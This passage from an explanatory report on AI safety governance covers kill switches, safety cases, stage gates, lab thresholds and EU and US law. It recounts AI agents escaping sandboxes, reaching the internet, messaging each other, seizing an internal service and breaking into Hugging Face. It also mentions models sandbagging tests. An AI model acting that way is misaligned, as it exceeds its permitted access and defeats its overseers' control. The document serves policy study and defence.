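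Experts whom Bloomberg interviewed doubt that a switch would be enough, according to Stan. Large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them. A central permission check like Control Room's partly solves this problem. If every server needs fresh permission to continue, the company doesn't have to find and unplug each one. The check doesn't help with published or stolen weights, which run without it.

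The regular checks in Newsom's order may be the most practical idea in the three proposals. In September, OpenAI expected an automatic stop to work and found out during a real incident that it didn't. Once a month, and sometimes on a Sunday, a company could start a harmless job, trigger the alarm without warning the staff, and time how long the job takes to actually stop.

A legal kill switch also needs a safe fallback for the people who rely on the model. If a thousand hospitals use the same model to prepare medication orders, a shutdown order could leave all of them short of doctors within an hour. The hospitals would need a tested way to work without the model. In some cases, slowing the system down would be safer than shutting it off, and the Lieu and Moran bill also allows orders to do that.

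## Deciding whether to proceed: safety cases, stage gates and legal duties

An emergency stop forces people to decide quickly about a system that is already running. Developers can make many of these decisions earlier and more calmly by first settling what evidence they need to continue work. They set out that evidence in a safety case and check it at a stage gate, a point in the lifecycle where work pauses until it passes a safety review.

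### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants to let it send payments by itself. The main danger is a fraudster who submits a forged invoice with a new bank account. A very short safety case might look like this (the figures are invented):

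| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Forged invoices can't cost the company more than €5,000 before someone notices. |
| Argument | Software outside the model limits payments to new accounts to €500 a day in total. An accountant phones the supplier within seven days of any change of account, so the loss stops at €3,500. |
| Evidence | The software blocked all 1,000 test payments above the limit. From January to June, accountants made all 120 calls within seven days. |
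| Assumptions | The agent can't change the limit or the list of suppliers. Accountants don't take the phone number from the invoice. |
| Doubts | Nobody has checked how quickly accountants call in August, when half of them are on holiday. |

The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Without it, a reader can't tell why 1,000 blocked payments support the claim that the loss will stay below €5,000. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in one published framework for AI, which gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

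If the calls take three weeks in August, the loss can reach 21 × €500, or €10,500, and the claim is false. The company can repair the case by having the software block any new account that nobody has confirmed after seven days.

### Why the case should begin at planning

That repair is easy while the company is still designing the payment software, but much harder in the week before release, when the company may discover that its supplier list doesn't record when an account changed. Nobody will have logged the phone calls either, and the company can't collect six months of evidence in a week. If it drafts the safety case at the planning stage, the company can see from the empty rows which records to keep and which assumptions to test.

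Some of the evidence for a language model's safety has to exist before training starts. A developer arguing that its model lacks dangerous knowledge of biology needs a record of what it filtered out of the pretraining data, because it can't easily reconstruct that record from the finished model.

In established practice, a safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired, and testing is one step in its argument. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development rather than because the planes didn't crash in tests.

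### How a false assumption undoes the argument

After one of its models reached the internet on 20 September 2026, OpenAI admitted in a statement, reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". According to the statement, the safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

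Some arithmetic shows how much can depend on one assumption. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model gets out during a training run at 1%, and the chance that the monitors then miss it at 10%. If these are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.1%. But the 1% assumes that the network block works as designed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the block has a gap which a persistent model is certain to find. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then

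0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%.

This is six times the original figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Halving the monitors' miss rate would bring the total down to 0.3%. Attacking the block repeatedly, until the chance of such a gap is only 1%, would bring it down to 0.2%. (All of these figures are invented, and in practice nobody knows the 5% either.)

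In September the monitors did detect the escape, but the run continued for hours. The safety case therefore also needed an assumption about what staff and software would do after an alarm, and evidence that they would do it.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI explained in November that it also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape the sandbox or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. These attacks test the assumption directly, but the evidence goes out of date because a block that stops today's strongest model may not stop the next one. The developer therefore has to repeat the attacks for each new model.

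### Thresholds and gates at frontier laboratories

Most frontier developers decide how much protection a model needs by using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires these development safeguards whether or not the company plans to release the model.

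In April 2025, OpenAI's thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among its research categories, which had no thresholds yet. These priorities were reasonable at the time, but the failures of 2026 involved both of those research categories.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". Feakins and colleagues note that both companies include safety cases in their frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, also lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards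 are ready.

Thresholds do little to establish when somebody has to check. OpenAI's November plan divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI trusts the model least and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, it needs broader access, so its alignment and the limits in the surrounding software matter more. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

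The early gates matter because models can now do harm before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares the July intrusion to a new aircraft that falls on bystanders during a test flight. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development.

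OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for a gate inside training that requires structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

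According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating and limit how often a model may recognise a test before work has to stop. It also recommends storing records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and setting up alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff and the public.

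### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to stop the work that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The dates and decisions below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp this in early July |
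| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and cancelled the agents' passwords |
| 7 July | Staff had closed the weaknesses they had found | OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
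| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems | Staff investigated, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

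The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that the evaluation measured how well models could find and exploit security weaknesses, so an alert about hacking could look like the test working as planned. Staff who run such a test need to agree beforehand which activity lies outside it.

The restart on 7 July looks worse. Staff had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but agents had just taken control of a service that was supposed to help contain them. A reviewer at a stage gate should have asked for evidence that the agents couldn't find another way out. The May observations would have made the need for that evidence much more urgent. The research model behind most of the intrusion had also trained during the period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, so if OpenAI had acted in May, it might have tested a different model in July.

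### Three decisions to wait

OpenAI's later decisions were more cautious. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, after evaluations showed that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the work was still paused on 18 August, pending stricter security, and that OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

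OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and expand monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework and introduce safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI presented these changes as part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the intrusion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

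Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that under the new rule, researchers can't proceed with their work until it meets the requirements, however long that takes. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is the main purpose of a stage gate.

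After the September escape, OpenAI imposed a broader pause, which lasted until 1 October. It stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again. Mediafax reports that OpenAI also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. Starting again is expensive, but it is sensible if the model may have learned during training that getting round restrictions works.

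In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from that month to January 2027, though no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment. It moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also begun to assess whether major new training methods are safe, and whether it can still monitor the resulting models, before it adopts them.

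This is the earliest of the three gates and comes before the developer spends months training the model. A developer that finds a problem after pretraining has a strong reason to keep the model and patch it.

These decisions show that companies can hold back valuable work, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that the gates catch problems in time, because both of OpenAI's broad pauses came after an escape. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much safer the delay will make its next model.

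### Can developers judge their own cases?

A company that writes a safety case, reviews it and profits from the outcome has a conflict of interest. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the decision.

Disclosure raises the same problem. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026, and that officials who knew about it chose not to make it public. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* includes OpenAI's response that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI may have interpreted its own criteria defensibly, but outsiders couldn't check that until the story came out.

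Developers can rightly reply that they know their systems far better than anyone else, and that outside reviewers need months to learn what staff already know. That is a good reason to give reviewers more time and access. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research had six days to examine OpenAI's information, according to Platformer. They produced a 91-page report. OpenAI had no legal duty to give them access, and their review came long after the decisions of June and July.

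In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misbehaving models. Kai Chen, its head of alignment research, said that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). Anthropic has gone further by working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring such evaluators by law. An evaluator who was in the building on 27 June could have questioned the advice to continue, but only if someone had told them about the alert.

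Rules also depend on people who are willing to object. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and argued that specific rules and new laws won't be enough without a change of culture. In the blog post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, which quotes Robinson at length, thezvi agrees that determined people can get round any set of rules, but wants better rules and laws as well. That seems right. An engineer who is afraid of losing a promotion may sign a weak safety case, and requiring a second signature won't help if the second engineer has the same fear.

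### How frontier safety cases differ from established practice

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it, and that much of the work on frontier AI uses the term "safety case" without adopting those methods.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. The developer tests the finished model, finds nothing bad enough to prevent its release and argues that it is therefore safe. The argument barely considers the choices made during design and training. They also criticise separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

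They warn of "paper safety", where people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. An example from aviation is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the outset that it was safe because Nimrods had flown for over thirty years. They treated the case largely as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the plane.

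Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that having to defend a conclusion makes people think worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether the people writing the safety case are still allowed to conclude that the system isn't safe. A useful precaution is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe.

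The criticism applies only partly to learned systems. An aircraft engineer can point to a design decision and explain which failure it prevents. The developer of a language model can do this for payment limits, filters and sandboxes, but hardly at all for behaviour that emerged from training. The safety case for that behaviour has to rest heavily on tests, whatever the developer's intentions. OpenAI's September guidelines answer part of the criticism by bringing safety cases into training, but they still cover one stage on its own.

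### Thresholds are hard to measure

A capability threshold works only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI said in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it paused the work without waiting for certainty. Pausing when a model might have crossed the threshold is safer than waiting for certainty, but it also delays some harmless models.

Tests can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability and testers may not know the best way to bring an ability out. Developers therefore try to measure the most a model can do, which can mean switching off its safeguards. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, ran without the classifiers that normally stop models from carrying out dangerous cyber activity, because OpenAI wanted to know the models' full ability before deciding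 which safeguards they needed.

Testing a model for a gate can itself be one of the most dangerous moments in its development, so the test needs its own safety case. For the July evaluation, that case would have had to argue that the isolation could contain a model that had no safeguards and whose hacking ability nobody had yet measured. It is hard to see how anyone could have argued this convincingly after 5 July.

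### Competition and moving promises

A developer that pauses at a stage gate may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is long for the industry, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which good practice by one company puts pressure on the others. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few people have done so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this mechanism but doubts that its benefits outweigh the harm of the wider race. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may give reasons they think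 it would like to hear. More importantly, a leading company also pushes its rivals to build powerful models faster, which does more harm than good if even its best safety practices are inadequate.

Companies can also change what a gate requires. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise, and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

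Developers need to revise their frameworks, since nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. OpenAI's rewrite appears to make its rules stricter. But a revision made just as a model approaches a threshold deserves suspicion. A company could reduce that suspicion by publishing the old and new text side by side, with its reasons for the changes, some months before the new version takes effect.

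### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes close to making safety by design a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, and the required steps essentially follow the order of precedence. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. They must then control the remaining risks and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

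The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to ignore the output or halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. They must also be aware of people's tendency to trust machines too much. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers must keep monitoring them after sale and report serious incidents.

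Most of this doesn't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but systems designed in the meantime may be expensive to change. The invoice agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, and the driver-assistance system is mainly covered by separate vehicle rules.

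Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Under Article 55 of the Act, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Providers that follow its safety chapter write a risk framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market.

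The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out a gap in European law. Legal duties apply once a provider places a model on the market, but most of the July intrusion was carried out by an internal model that OpenAI never released. European law is therefore weakest before release, when the worst incidents of 2026 began.

### California's law and the federal bills

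California fills part of that gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

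SB 53 lets developers set the thresholds for their own stage gates. A company must disclose its thresholds and keep to them, but the state can't stop a model from passing a gate. A company with vague thresholds can comply more easily than one that makes precise promises.

OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it describes how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own decisions. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the document classifies a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident as systemic. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. Computing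 power is easy to measure, but a model trained with too little to meet the thresholds can still be dangerous.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals besides the kill-switch bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

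- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others.

Approval before release, a familiar kind of gate, would have come too late for the July intrusion. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before training and before internal use, and wants regulators to be able to block both. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would give federal agencies six months to publish a common scale of AI hazards modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would require specific safeguards, and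 independent examiners would check them inside the companies. A common scale would stop companies from setting their own thresholds, but the agencies would have the same difficulty measuring them.

Government evaluators inside the companies would have the best chance of seeing decisions like those of June and July while staff could still change them. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it quickly, companies would go through several more generations of models under gates they largely define themselves.
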